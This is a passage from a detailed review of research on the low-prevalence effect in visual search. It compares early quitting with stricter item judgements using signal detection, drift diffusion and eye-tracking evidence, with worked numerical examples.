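Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects two parameters, and built both into their multiple-decision model. An article by the Association for Psychological Science, *Visual Search Gets Real*, expresses them as the questions "Is it a target?" and "Should I quit?" An observer answers both repeatedly during a single trial:

1. **Select an item.** Attention goes to one of the items in the display, usually one that looks promising.
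2. **Judge it.** The observer compares the evidence from that item with the item-level criterion. If the evidence is strong enough, the observer answers "present" and the trial ends in a hit or a false alarm.
3. **Add to the quitting signal.** If the observer rejects the item, the signal to stop searching grows.
4. **Stop or continue.** If the signal has reached the quitting threshold, the observer answers "absent". Otherwise, the observer selects another item and repeats the steps.

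If a bag holds ten objects and a partly hidden gun is the seventh most promising, an observer at 50% prevalence might be prepared to check nine, reach the gun and find the evidence just strong enough to answer "present". At 2% prevalence, the observer could miss the gun either by stopping after six objects or by reaching it but requiring stronger evidence and taking it for a hair dryer.

At high prevalence, the two changes both raise the false alarm rate. Suppose an observer has a 2% chance of mistaking a harmless object for a weapon at each inspection, independently each time. Ten inspections then give an 18% chance of a false alarm. If a higher quitting threshold leads the observer to make 20 inspections, some of them second looks at the same object, the chance rises to 33%. To reach the 58% that Wolfe and Van Wert found, the chance of a mistake at each inspection would also have to rise,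 to about 4.2%. The 2% rate and the inspection counts are only illustrative, but a longer search can produce more false alarms even if the observer's standard of evidence stays the same.

Wolfe and Van Wert argue that their results do not support a model in which prevalence changes only an overall decision criterion. Such a model treats the display as a single piece of evidence, so it does not explain when observers stop searching. Their own model is weaker at high prevalence because it assumes that observers answer "absent" whenever they end a search without finding a target. An observer who knows that 98 out of 100 bags contain a weapon may instead guess that one is present. Some of the false alarms at 98% prevalence could be such guesses.

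### Shorter searches without feedback, and the effect of age

Goodhew and Edwards (2024) made a larger and more recent comparison of search times in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, which analysed online searches by 380 people aged 20 to 80. Each display contained ten overlapping photographs of everyday objects, and the target was a gun. Everyone completed 400 trials at 4% prevalence and 400 at 50%, in random order. The same 16 gun displays appeared in both conditions, so a difference in how often people found those guns could not come from the pictures.

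| | 4% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, same 16 displays | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| False alarms | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Response time, no gun | 1,820 ms | 2,301 ms |
| Response time, same 16 gun displays | 1,381 ms | 1,015 ms |

People spent about 21% less time on gun-free displays when guns were rare. The instructions told participants whether guns would be rare or common, but participants received no feedback after the practice trials. Low prevalence can therefore shorten searches without feedback about misses, so the Chun and Wolfe rule cannot be the only way people set their thresholds.

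Response times on the gun displays changed in the opposite direction, rising by about a third of a second when guns were rare. In Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment, target-present times stayed constant. Early stopping alone should, if anything, make hits slightly faster on average, because observers who stop sooner no longer find the targets that take longest to reach. The delay could come from a higher item-level criterion, since observers would need more time to gather enough evidence that an object was a gun, or from hesitation before pressing an unfamiliar key.

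Goodhew and Edwards were mainly interested in age. Older adults tend to respond more slowly in many tasks, either because they process information more slowly or because they choose to be more careful. The study measured the quitting threshold by response time on gun-free displays at 4% prevalence, and processing speed by response time on gun displays at 50% prevalence. Both times increased with age, and each was still related to age after controlling for the other. Older people seemed to process the display more slowly and also to be more persistent.

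Older people also had a slightly smaller low-prevalence effect, but the correlation was only −0.13, so age accounted for less than 2% of the variation between people. Older people's greater persistence went with a smaller effect and their slower processing with a larger one, and the statistical analysis suggested that these two influences nearly cancelled out. An earlier study by Thomson and Goodhew, which did not focus on age, found a much stronger relationship between persistence and success, with a correlation of 0.66 between target-absent response time and the share of rare targets found.

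These correlations fit the idea that early stopping causes misses, but they do not prove it, because people who search for longer may also be more motivated or judge each object more carefully. In addition, sixteen rare targets per person give only a rough estimate of that person's miss rate, and target-absent response time partly reflects processing speed, as Goodhew and Edwards acknowledge.

### Quitting also depends on how quickly targets turn up

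Becker and colleagues investigated what people might use to set their quitting threshold when they aren't told about their misses. They still know how long it took to find the targets they didn't miss. Experimenters can ordinarily make targets quicker to find only by making them more conspicuous, which also changes how many other items are worth inspecting. Becker and colleagues avoided this by inserting the target during the search.

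Each display contained 24 small, dim red rings on a black background, each with a tiny gap on one side. The target was a ring with its gap at the top. Every display started without a target. On target trials, the computer waited two seconds in one block and four seconds in the other, then inserted the target during the observer's next eye movement, where the eye was about to land. People do not see changes that happen during an eye movement, so the target seemed to have been there all along. Both blocks used the same kind of target-free display.

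In the first experiment, 38 participants searched at 50% prevalence and gave up 0.65 seconds sooner on target-free displays in the two-second block than in the four-second block. A second experiment, with 37 new participants and 80% prevalence, found a difference of 1.08 seconds. Becker and colleagues also tested a control group, for whom the target was present from the start and took about six seconds to find. Participants in the two-second block of the second experiment answered "absent" about 25% faster than this group. This comparison is between different people, so the smaller differences between blocks are better evidence of how far one person's threshold moves.

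Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that participants looked at 77% of the rings before answering "absent" in the two-second block and 81% in the four-second block. The difference in the first experiment was similar but weaker, just short of statistical significance. Becker and colleagues regard the combination of fewer inspected items and a faster answer as the hallmark of a lower quitting threshold. However, the four-percentage-point difference in the second experiment is only about one ring in 24. At roughly a third of a second per ring, that explains about a third of the time saved. Participants also spent 13 milliseconds less on each ring, which explains some of the rest, and they may have taken fewer second looks.

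A third experiment tested whether people also respond to how variable the finding times are. Two groups with the same average finding time but very different variability gave up at about the same time, even though it seems wise to wait longer when targets sometimes take five seconds than when they always appear after about three. People generally searched far longer than they needed to find the targets. In the two-second block of the second experiment, they continued for an average of 5.8 seconds, or almost nine standard deviations, beyond the usual time to find a target.

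The time people take to find targets may help explain why thresholds do not collapse at low prevalence, although the simple version of Chun and Wolfe's rule predicts that they will. People learn from even a few successful searches that targets can take some time to find. But the experiments did not test very rare targets, and they do not show that prevalence always changes the time people spend on target-free displays. Target-absent searches took no longer at 80% prevalence than at 50%, although the two experiments used different people and were not designed for that comparison.

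The same influence can cause misses when a search has both easy and hard targets. *How did I miss that?* describes searches in which the target could be either one of several specific objects or any member of several categories. People found the specific objects faster. If those quick finds help to set the quitting threshold, people will often give up before they find a category target, and in the experiments they did miss category targets at a high rate. A radiologist could likewise miss an unexpected abnormality that takes longer to find than the one under investigation.

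The effort of answering also seems to matter. In *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search* (Durgin, McDaniel and Moher, 2026), people pressed three keys to answer "absent" and one to answer "present", or the other way round. When "absent" required three keys, they spent longer on displays without a target and missed fewer targets. They may have searched longer to avoid the extra effort, but they may also have answered "present" more readily when in doubt. The false-alarm rates would help distinguish these possibilities.

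### Conspicuous distractors and misleading cues

Jeff Moher, a co-author of the key-press study, has also found that a single object can shorten a search. In *Distracting Objects Induce Early Quitting in Visual Search* (2020), he added a conspicuous but irrelevant object to some displays. This distractor slowed people down when a target was present, as such objects usually do by attracting attention, but when there was no target, people answered "absent" faster with it. They also missed more targets with the distractor, and Moher concluded that it had led them to stop early. The effect appeared in two experiments with 200 people each, one of them at low prevalence, and in a third with 75 people and different displays.

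Observers reliably stop searching sooner when a distractor is present, but the effect can be small. In a later laboratory replication, *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, target-absent responses took 1,650 milliseconds with the distractor and 1,726 without it. Lawrence and colleagues found in *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy* (2023) that stressing speed or accuracy changed the size of the effect but did not remove it.

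Moher's interpretation has since changed. In *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025) varied the distractor's appearance. When the distractor shared a feature with the target, the pattern reversed. Peng, He and colleagues (2025), in *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target turns early quitting*, also found that a distractor resembling the target delayed "absent" answers. If any conspicuous object lowered the quitting threshold, its resemblance to the target should not matter so much. Becker, Moher and colleagues suggest that the distractor instead changes how fast evidence builds up. A large object that is obviously not the target gives quick evidence for "absent", so the observer reaches the same threshold sooner.

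Under this reinterpretation, a faster "absent" answer in the prevalence experiments can mean that the observer lowered the threshold or reached an unchanged one faster. Expecting a target to be unlikely could speed up the rejection of each item, which would also shorten the search. Conspicuous objects cannot explain the shorter searches, because the displays are of the same kind when targets are rare.

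Cues that are usually helpful can have a similar effect. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) imitated computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious places on a medical image. They analysed data from 163 people who looked for a T among Ls on a background resembling breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw a red circle that marked the T on 75% of target trials and an L on the other 25%. For another group, these percentages were reversed. Both groups also saw a circle around an L in half of the displays without a T. A control group saw no circles.

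Overall, people who saw the reliable circles found 78% of the targets, compared with 63% in the control group. But when a reliable circle marked the wrong letter, they found only 42%. They also answered "absent" in 3,282 milliseconds when a target-free display had a circle, compared with 4,448 in the control group. Moher and colleagues found no such drawbacks with the unreliable circles.

Most of this speed did not depend on seeing a circle. The group with reliable circles was fast on target-free displays even without one, at 3,534 milliseconds, and only a quarter of a second faster when a circle appeared around the wrong letter. People in this group seem to have searched for less time in general, perhaps because they expected a circle to show them the target if there was one.

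That expectation was partly justified. When a reliable circle marked an L, there was a 20% chance of a T elsewhere in the display, compared with 43% when the circle was unreliable. A wrong but usually reliable cue therefore made a target less likely than the overall prevalence of 33%, and people may have shortened their searches for the same reason that they do when targets are rare. They missed more than half of the targets in these displays.

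Shorter searches may not explain all of these extra misses. In a later experiment in *Early quitting in visual search*, a cue shown before the display replaced the red circle. When this cue was wrong, people missed fewer targets than they did with a wrong circle, although they took about as long to respond when no target was present. The cue was also less useful when it was right. People found 72% of the targets it indicated, compared with 92% of those marked by a circle.

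## Can accuracy and response times alone tell the two mechanisms apart?

Researchers usually infer a more conservative criterion from a fall in both hits and false alarms, and a lower quitting threshold from faster "absent" answers. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the effect in these terms. Neither inference is safe, because stopping early also reduces hits and false alarms, and a change in how people judge each item can also make "absent" answers faster.

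### Early stopping raises c

The trial-level criterion, c, is calculated from answers to whole displays, whereas the item-level criterion applies to each item the observer inspects. An example with assumed values shows how much the two can differ.

An observer looks for one target among 20 items, inspecting them in random order and never checking one twice. The observer accepts an inspected target with a probability of 0.90 and mistakes an inspected distractor for a target with a probability of 0.005. Accepting any item ends the search with the answer "present". If the observer has inspected n items and accepted none, the answer is "absent". With h and f for the two probabilities, the false-alarm rate and hit rate are:

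F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

H = (n/20) × [1 − (1 − h)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹] + (1 − n/20) × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ]

The first part of H covers trials where the target is among the n items. The second covers trials where it is not, so the observer can score a hit only by mistaking a distractor for the target. Raising the item-level criterion by half a standard deviation lowers h to 0.78 and f to about 0.001.

| Items inspected | Item-level criterion | H | F | d′ | c |
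|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Original | 0.91 | 0.095 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| 10 | Original | 0.48 | 0.049 | 1.6 | 0.86 |
| 20 | Stricter | 0.79 | 0.021 | 2.8 | 0.62 |
| 18 | Stricter | 0.71 | 0.019 | 2.6 | 0.76 |
| 16 | Stricter | 0.63 | 0.017 | 2.5 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the observer judges each inspected item as before but stops halfway. Hits fall because half of the targets are among the items the observer never reaches. False alarms fall because the observer has only ten chances to make one. As a result, c rises by almost 0.9, more than it does when the observer inspects every item with a stricter criterion.

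The two criteria also differ in the first row. An observer who accepts 90% of targets but only one distractor in 200 requires strong evidence to accept an item, and the usual formula applied to single items gives a c of 0.65. The trial-level c is still 0, because the observer could wrongly accept any of the 20 distractors.

Stopping the search halfway lowers d′ by a full unit, while a stricter item-level criterion raises it slightly, but these changes offset each other when the two mechanisms occur together. An observer who adopts the stricter criterion and inspects 18 items has the same d′ as at the start, to one decimal place, and a c that is 0.78 higher. Fleck and Mitroff also found a flat d′ and a 0.78 rise in c in their search for tools. Their observers made far fewer false alarms than this imaginary one, so the example does not fit their data in detail, but it shows that their result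 is compatible with a mixture of the two mechanisms. Stopping early causes about two fifths of the additional misses in the example. If the observer inspects only 16 items, it causes more than half of them, and d′ is still only slightly lower than at the start.

In the pooled evidence, d′ does not reliably change with prevalence. This is evidence against the possibility that observers search in random order and stop early much more often when targets are rare, with nothing offsetting the effect on d′. It does not show that only the criterion shifts.

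Even that conclusion depends on the order of inspection. If the observer checks promising items first, so that the target is among the first ten on 90% of trials, stopping after ten items with the original criterion gives a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0.37, so early stopping alone can produce a conservative shift with almost no loss of sensitivity. This calculation assumes that observers are equally likely to mistake any distractor for the target. If the promising distractors also cause most of the mistakes, early stopping will reduce false alarms less and raise c less.

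The alternative measure dₐ, which Sterchi and colleagues recommend, could in principle help. Only the item-level criterion changes between the first and third rows, and z(H) falls by 0.54 and z(F) by 0.73, which gives a slope of 0.74. With that slope, dₐ is 2.6 in both rows but 2.2 in the last, which reflects the loss from stopping early. However, the slope has to come from a comparison in which the extent of the search stays the same. Estimating it from the first and last rows would give 1.2, and dₐ would then show no loss. Confidence ratings and instructions to report more liberally are better sources for the slope than a comparison between prevalence levels.

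### Guesses after the search has stopped

Like the multiple-decision model, the example leaves out guesses that a target is present in the unsearched part of a display. Two studies show that people make such guesses, and make them more often when targets are common.

In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search*, Schwark, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) gave observers a way to reveal such guesses. Observers searched for an X among other letters, with an X on either 50% or 96% of trials. They could click on the X or press a button that meant "present" without showing where it was. Clicking on the X earned bonus points, so observers who had found it had a reason to click. They still used the button often, especially when the search was difficult and when targets were common. In two further experiments with a difficult search, observers reported targets faster at high prevalence, and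 they showed a similar pattern even when no display contained a target. Because there was no target to find in those displays, expectation must have produced at least those answers.

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, controlled how much of the display people saw before they guessed. Forty students (39 in the analysis) looked for a T among Ls in displays of 24 letters, at prevalences of 10%, 50% and 90%. On a third of the trials, they searched for as long as they liked. On the others, an eye tracker counted their fixations (the pauses between eye movements), and the display vanished after five or ten, at which point they had to answer. Peltier and Becker discarded false alarms made before the display vanished, since those students might have mistaken an L for a T.

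| Prevalence | False alarms after 5 fixations | False alarms after 10 fixations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 34% | 22% |
| 90% | 68% | 61% |

Students guessed "present" more often when targets were common and less often when they had seen more of the display. If misidentification were the only cause of these guesses, students would have guessed "present" more often after seeing more of the display, because each additional letter is another chance to mistake an L for a T.

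Peltier and Becker compared these rates with those of an ideal guesser. At 90% prevalence, students had looked at about five different letters after ten fixations. Multiplying 90% by the share of letters still uninspected gives 72%, somewhat above the 61% that students guessed. But 72% is the probability, before the search starts, that a target is present and is not among those five letters. A student who has looked at the five letters without finding the target can also rule out the trials on which it was among them, which raises the probability to 88% by Bayes' rule. Students therefore fell further short of the ideal than Peltier and Becker's comparison suggests, although the gap would be smaller if they also ruled out some letters without looking directly at them, as they may have done. To get as many correct answers as possible, a student would always guess "present" when the probability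 is 88%, and would never do so at 10% prevalence.

Forcing people to answer might make them guess when they otherwise would not. To check, Peltier and Becker examined trials that students ended themselves. False alarms made up 1.3% of these trials when there was no limit, 4.3% when the limit was ten fixations and 7.5% when it was five. They interpret this as further evidence that people guess more when they have seen less. But the share could rise even if nobody guessed. To count as self-ended under a limit of five, an answer had to come before the fifth fixation. Few people conclude that quickly that a display has no target, so "present" answers, including mistaken ones, would make up a larger share of these trials. The trials on which the display vanished are better evidence that people guess more when they have seen less.

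Guessing changes both c and d′. Suppose the observer who inspects ten items with the original item-level criterion guesses "present" after 10% of unsuccessful searches when targets are common, but never when they are rare. At high prevalence, d′ is 1.1 and c is 0.49. When targets become rare and the guessing stops, d′ rises to 1.6 and c to 0.86, even though the observer inspects the same number of items and judges each one the same way.

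Peltier and Becker's results show how misleading the trial-level measures can be. The table below covers the trials that students ended themselves. Its d′ and c values come from the students' average hit and false-alarm rates, and its response times are for correct answers.

| Prevalence | H | F | d′ | c | Letters inspected | Time to answer "absent" | Time to answer "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
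| 10% | 44% | 1.4% | 2.1 | 1.17 | 7.3 | 5.4 s | 4.1 s |
| 50% | 67% | 10.3% | 1.7 | 0.41 | 9.6 | 7.0 s | 4.6 s |
| 90% | 82% | 28.2% | 1.5 | −0.17 | 12.9 | 8.7 s | 5.5 s |

When prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, students inspected about a quarter fewer letters, yet d′ rose. Someone with only the hit and false-alarm rates would see a large conservative shift and no sign that the search had become shorter. Fewer guesses, a stricter item-level criterion, or both could have raised d′ by more than the shorter search lowered it. The estimates are rough because each student had only about nine target trials of this kind at each prevalence.

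### Why response times do not settle the matter

Response time alone cannot show whether an observer who answers "absent" sooner has checked fewer items or rejected each one faster. Suppose an observer checks all 20 items at 100 milliseconds each, taking two seconds. If targets become rare and the "absent" time falls to 1.6 seconds, the observer may be checking 16 items at the same speed, or all 20 at 80 milliseconds each. Stopping after 16 items leaves a fifth of the display unsearched, while faster rejection could make the observer dismiss more targets. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, faster "absent" answers did go with fewer inspected letters.

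Misses are also hard to predict from the time saved. In Goodhew and Edwards's online gun search, people spent 21% less time on gun-free displays when guns were rare, and the share of guns they missed rose from 5% to 14%. It would have risen to about 25% if they had searched 21% less of each display in random order. Part of every response time is spent on steps other than search, such as pressing the key, and people probably look first where a gun is most likely to be, so neither the time saved nor the area skipped translates directly into missed guns.

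The time people take to answer "present" correctly doesn't clearly separate the two mechanisms either. When targets were rare, this time fell in Peltier and Becker's experiment, rose in Goodhew and Edwards's and stayed the same in Wolfe and Van Wert's. In the example, an observer who checks all 20 items reaches the target at the 10.5th inspection on average. If the observer stops after 16, the average drops to the 8.5th, so correct "present" answers become 200 milliseconds faster. A stricter item-level criterion could slow them by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged even though both mechanisms were at work.

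### The drift diffusion model

Averages use only part of the information in response times. The drift diffusion model uses answers and times together, including the spread of the times and the speed of errors. Roger Ratcliff introduced it in 1978, and Trueblood applied it to novices and experts. In the model, noisy evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches an upper bound for "present" or a lower bound for "absent". The drift is the average rate at which the evidence moves in one direction, and stronger evidence makes it steeper. Setting the bounds further apart makes decisions slower but more accurate.

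Rare targets could move the starting point closer to the "absent" bound, or shift the drift towards "absent" for every stimulus.

Let a be the distance between the bounds, z the height of the starting point above the lower bound and v the drift. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability of answering "present" is:

P = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

The next table again uses assumed values. The bounds are 2 apart. Without bias, the starting point (z) is 1, and the drift is +1 for targets and −1 for non-targets. The starting-point bias lowers z to 0.7, and the drift bias subtracts 0.4 from both drifts. Times are in arbitrary units and exclude the time needed to see the stimulus and press the key.

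| | Hits | False alarms | Mean time of hits | Mean time of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 88% | 12% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Starting point closer to "absent" | 77% | 6% | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Drift shifted towards "absent" | 77% | 6% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A bias in starting point and a bias in drift produce almost the same hit and false-alarm rates, so d′ and c cannot distinguish them. But misses are much faster than hits when the starting point has moved, and as slow as hits when the drift has changed. Being able to distinguish the two biases is the main advantage of fitting response times as well as answers.

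In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues make the same point about c with a visual illusion. They simulated observers who judged whether a line was long or short. Arrow-like tails made the lines look 13% longer or shorter, while the observers' cut-off between short and long stayed at 6 centimetres. The illusion altered only how long the lines looked, but it changed c and not d′.

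### What the model shows in simple decisions

The model works well when people make one decision about one thing. Students at Ohio State University judged whether a grid contained a low or a high number of asterisks. When one answer was correct three times as often as the other, a shift in the starting point explained their answers and response times. When the experimenters instead moved the dividing line between "low" and "high", the drift shifted. In an experiment that tested both frequency and rewards on the same six students, rewards that favoured one answer moved the starting point only about a third as far as frequency did. For one of the six, a shift in drift explained the effect of frequency better than a shift in the starting point.

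Trueblood (2022), in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, describes the three experiments behind the finding that prevalence mainly biases the starting point in novices and the drift in experts. People decided whether a single white blood cell was a blast, an abnormal cell associated with acute leukaemia. A neural network estimated the log odds, o, that each image showed a blast, and the drift for image i was:

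driftᵢ = u + v × oᵢ

In this equation, v is the weight people give to the evidence in the image, and u is a bias that applies to every image. Prevalence could change u or the starting point.

*Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (Trueblood et al., 2021) reports the experiments, which compared 96 students as novices with 19 medical laboratory professionals as experts. The difference between the groups was one of degree. But only the students worked at low prevalence, with blasts on 10% or 25% of trials. The professionals worked at 50% and 90%, so their results show how experts respond when targets become very common. Applying those results to rare targets assumes that the same bias would operate in reverse.

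Trueblood offers a further sign that the students and professionals made different kinds of error. She replaced each answer with one based on the same person's answers to the seven most similar images. At 50% prevalence, this raised the students' accuracy from 69% to 74% but lowered the professionals' from 90% to 84%. Trueblood suggests that the students' errors were more random, so averaging removed some of them, while the professionals' errors were systematic. However, people who are right 90% of the time have few random errors to remove, whatever their bias.

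A drift bias is also limited evidence of a change in perception, because it can arise without one. In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev showed people a number, such as 138, and asked which of two overlapping distributions it came from, one with a mean of 120 and the other with a mean of 140. Before each number, a cue told people whether one distribution was three times as likely as the other. The cue could not make 138 look like a different number, but it shifted both the starting point and the drift in two experiments. The laboratory professionals may therefore have seen the cells the same way at every prevalence but interpreted them differently.

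### Why one decision is a poor model of a long search

In *Inter-trial effects in visual pop-out search*, Allenmark, Müller and Shi (2018) applied the model to displays in which the target differed from everything else in colour or orientation, so observers could spot it without inspecting the items one by one. When targets were rare, observers answered "absent" faster and "present" more slowly, and they made more errors when a target did appear. In the best-fitting model, the effect of frequency came from a starting point that moved after each trial towards the answer that had recently been correct. A fast "absent" answer therefore does not by itself show that observers abandoned a search, because the same change in speed occurs when there is hardly any search to abandon.

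The model is much less suitable when observers have to search item by item, because its drift stays constant, on average, throughout a trial. In a crowded suitcase, each harmless object that the observer rejects makes a weapon a little less likely, but a single object may then reverse the conclusion. The evidence on a target trial therefore changes direction when the observer reaches the target, and on some trials the observer never reaches it.

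A single starting point also combines the two changes that researchers want to separate. Moving it towards "absent" reduces the evidence needed to end the search with nothing found, as a lower quitting threshold would, and increases the evidence needed to respond "present", as a stricter item-level criterion would. If the distance between the bounds stays the same, these two changes are always equal in size. A good fit would show that people were biased towards "absent", but not whether they had overlooked the weapon or dismissed it.

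According to *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, Ratcliff's original model described how people judge whether something matches an item in memory. It ran a separate diffusion process for each remembered item, all at the same time, rather than treating the set as one decision. The first match produced a "yes", and a "no" required every comparison to fail. A model of visual search also needs a rule for stopping early, because people often answer "absent" before they have checked everything. Later search models include such a rule. For example, the competitive guided search model of Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues uses a quit unit, and some rivals combine a quit unit with a separate diffusion process for each item.

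Models that can represent a stricter item-level criterion and an earlier stop separately are more flexible, which makes them harder to test. The same answers and response times may fit an observer who checks a few items slowly or one who checks many quickly. To distinguish these two cases, researchers need to know which items the observer looked at and for how long.

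## What do eye movements show about the targets that are missed?

An eye tracker can record where an observer is looking up to a thousand times a second. If a baggage screener misses a gun, the recording shows whether the screener's eyes landed on it, and for how long. According to *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, researchers had based their models of the prevalence effect largely on response times and accuracy before they began to record eye movements. They can therefore use the recordings to test those models against evidence that played little part in building them.

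### Search errors and identification errors

During a search, the eyes alternate between fixations, which are pauses, and saccades, which are quick jumps. People usually make three or four fixations a second and take in very little during the jumps. Vision is sharp only in a small central area, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, as Hollands (2024) explains in *A Behavioural Perspective of Visual Search and the Low Prevalence Effect*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waikato. People therefore have to move their eyes to examine small objects closely.

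Eye-tracking studies of prevalence divide misses into search errors (sometimes called selection errors), in which the observer's eyes never land on the target, and identification errors, in which they land on it but the observer does not report it. In the multiple-decision model, a lower quitting threshold leads to more search errors, and a stricter item-level criterion leads to more identification errors.

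An older scheme, which Kundel and colleagues introduced in 1978, splits identification errors by how long the observer looked. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes its three categories.

| What the eyes did | Two-way scheme | Kundel's scheme | Mechanism usually inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never landed on or near the target | Search error | Search error | Lower quitting threshold |
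| Landed there for a fraction of a second | Identification error | Recognition error | Stricter item-level criterion |
| Stayed there for longer | Identification error | Decision error | Stricter item-level criterion |

The last column is least certain for recognition errors. Deciding that a shape is harmless after studying it requires some standard of evidence, but an observer who only glances at it may not have reached a decision at all.

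### Looking at a target and seeing it

The functional visual field is the area around a fixation in which observers can identify some items without looking straight at them. In one of Wolfe and colleagues' letter searches, people took about 63 to 75 milliseconds longer to find the target for each additional letter. The increase would have been 125 to 150 milliseconds if they had needed a separate fixation for every letter, so they seem to have processed about two letters per fixation.

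An observer may see a target out of the corner of the eye, judge it harmless and look elsewhere. The eye tracker records no fixation on the target, so the miss counts as a search error even though the observer rejected the item. Counting fixations near the target as well as on it reduces this problem, but it can also count unnoticed targets as seen, because people often fail to notice a target right beside the point they are looking at. Wolfe and colleagues report that when the eyes are next to a target, the next fixation lands on it only about half the time. The figure is much the same for mammographers whose eyes are about one degree from a lesion. Whether such a miss counts as a search error or an identification error depends on how large an area the researcher draws around the target.

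Observers can also look directly at a target too briefly to identify it. Hollands cites evidence that people need at least 70 milliseconds of undisturbed viewing to recognise an image, and notes that preparing a saccade takes at least 100 milliseconds, so observers spend part of each fixation planning where to look next. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that observers sometimes leave an item before they finish identifying it. Such a miss counts as an identification error, even though the observer may have required no more evidence than usual to report a target.

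In *Comparing target detection errors in visual search and manually-assisted search*, participants made the same kind of mistake when they used a computer mouse to unpack heaps of objects. They often moved the target without noticing it, and did so more often when targets were rare. The study suggests that low prevalence makes people less diligent in general. If so, they would scrutinize each object less, and identification errors would rise without any change in the item-level criterion.

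### Fewer items inspected, and less time on each distractor

In *Decision processes in visual search as a function of target prevalence*, Peltier and Becker (2016) tested the multiple-decision model. They considered the evidence for a change in the quitting threshold robust, but saw little support for a change in the item-level criterion. They tracked observers' eyes during searches at high, medium and low prevalence, and classified each miss by whether the observer had looked at the target.

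Both mechanisms seemed to contribute to the misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) report in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* that observers looked at fewer items before answering "absent" when targets were rare, and found targets only about half as often at 10% prevalence as at 50%. At 10% prevalence, 76% of the misses were search errors and 24% were identification errors.

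Observers who stop early look at fewer targets, so they have fewer opportunities to misidentify one. If they had judged each item as before, identification errors should have become less frequent as prevalence fell. These errors became more frequent instead, which is stronger evidence for a change in how observers judge items than the modest 24% might suggest.

Peltier and Becker also measured dwell time, the time the eyes spend on an item. As prevalence fell, observers spent less time on distractors and more time on targets. Signal detection theory makes no predictions about time, so Peltier and Becker proposed a drift diffusion model of the decision about each item. In this model, when targets are rare, observers need less evidence to reject an item and more to accept it, so they reject distractors sooner and take longer to accept targets.

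The dwell times fit a change in the starting point, which is how *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the effect of prevalence. They also fit a change in drift, however. The assumed values that illustrated the two biases earlier give these mean decision times for a single item, in the same arbitrary units:

| | Rejecting a distractor | Accepting a target |
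|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Starting point closer to "distractor" | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Drift shifted towards "distractor" | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Both biases make rejections faster and acceptances slower, by similar amounts. Dwell times on targets that observers looked at but missed would be a better test, because only a shift in the starting point makes misses much faster than hits.

When targets are rare, people look longer at targets and leave distractors sooner, which is good evidence that prevalence changes how they judge individual items. A general loss of diligence explains this pattern less well, because less careful observers should spend less time on targets too. Hesitation over a rarely used key could explain the longer time on targets, since people tend to keep looking at a target once they have found it, but it would not make them leave distractors sooner.

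People answer "absent" faster when targets are rare because they skip more items and also spend less time on each item they look at.

Other studies support parts of this account. *An Individual Differences Approach to Improving Low Target Prevalence Visual Search Performance* (Peltier, 2017) reviews several, including *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015). As prevalence fell, people in these studies became less likely to recognise a target they had looked at, and slower to recognise it when they did, but the researchers did not analyse the time spent on distractors. Peltier and Becker replicated their own findings in a second experiment that showed the items in a rapid stream.

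### When one target is rare but targets are common

By contrast, Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual failures in the selection and identification of low-prevalence targets*, found that overall, lower prevalence mainly led observers to misidentify the rare target, and had less effect on whether they looked at it. Observers searched for two targets at once. One appeared on 45% of trials and the other on 5%, so half of the displays contained a target. The two targets looked different in one experiment and similar in the other.

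The design probably explains much of the difference. Godwin and colleagues kept overall prevalence at 50% so that early quitting could not account for their results. An observer who has found nothing halfway through a display does not know which target it might contain and cannot stop searching for the rare one while still searching for the common one, so a single quitting threshold applies to both.

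The observer has good reason to judge the two targets differently. Before the search begins, each item in a 20-item display has a 2.25% chance of being the common target and a 0.25% chance of being the rare one, a ninefold difference. In a search for a single target, lowering prevalence from 50% to 10% reduces each item's chance of being the target from 2.5% to 0.5%, a fivefold difference. Godwin and colleagues' design therefore gave observers more reason to change their item-level criterion than Peltier and Becker's comparison of 50% with 10% did, but no reason to stop sooner than in an ordinary search at 50% prevalence.

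The two studies are therefore compatible. Godwin and colleagues' results show that rarity can increase identification errors when observers have no special reason to stop early, but they cannot show how often people stop early when all targets are rare. Other differences between the two studies' tasks may also have contributed to their different results. A firmer test would use the same observers and displays, making first one target rare and then both.

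### Search errors without a change in when people stop

Observers could make more search errors for the rare target even with a single quitting threshold. If they look first at items that resemble the common target, they will more often stop before reaching the rare one. The eye-tracking experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found evidence that observers do look at those items first.

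Thirty-two students looked for a T or an O in displays of 24 items. The distractors were Qs and shapes resembling an L. In the control block, each target appeared on 10% of trials. The other block had the same mix of ordinary trials plus 50 "probe" trials, which always contained a target and ended with feedback. Four-fifths of the probes contained the same target. The results below are for the ordinary trials only. Identification errors were calculated by subtracting search errors from total misses.

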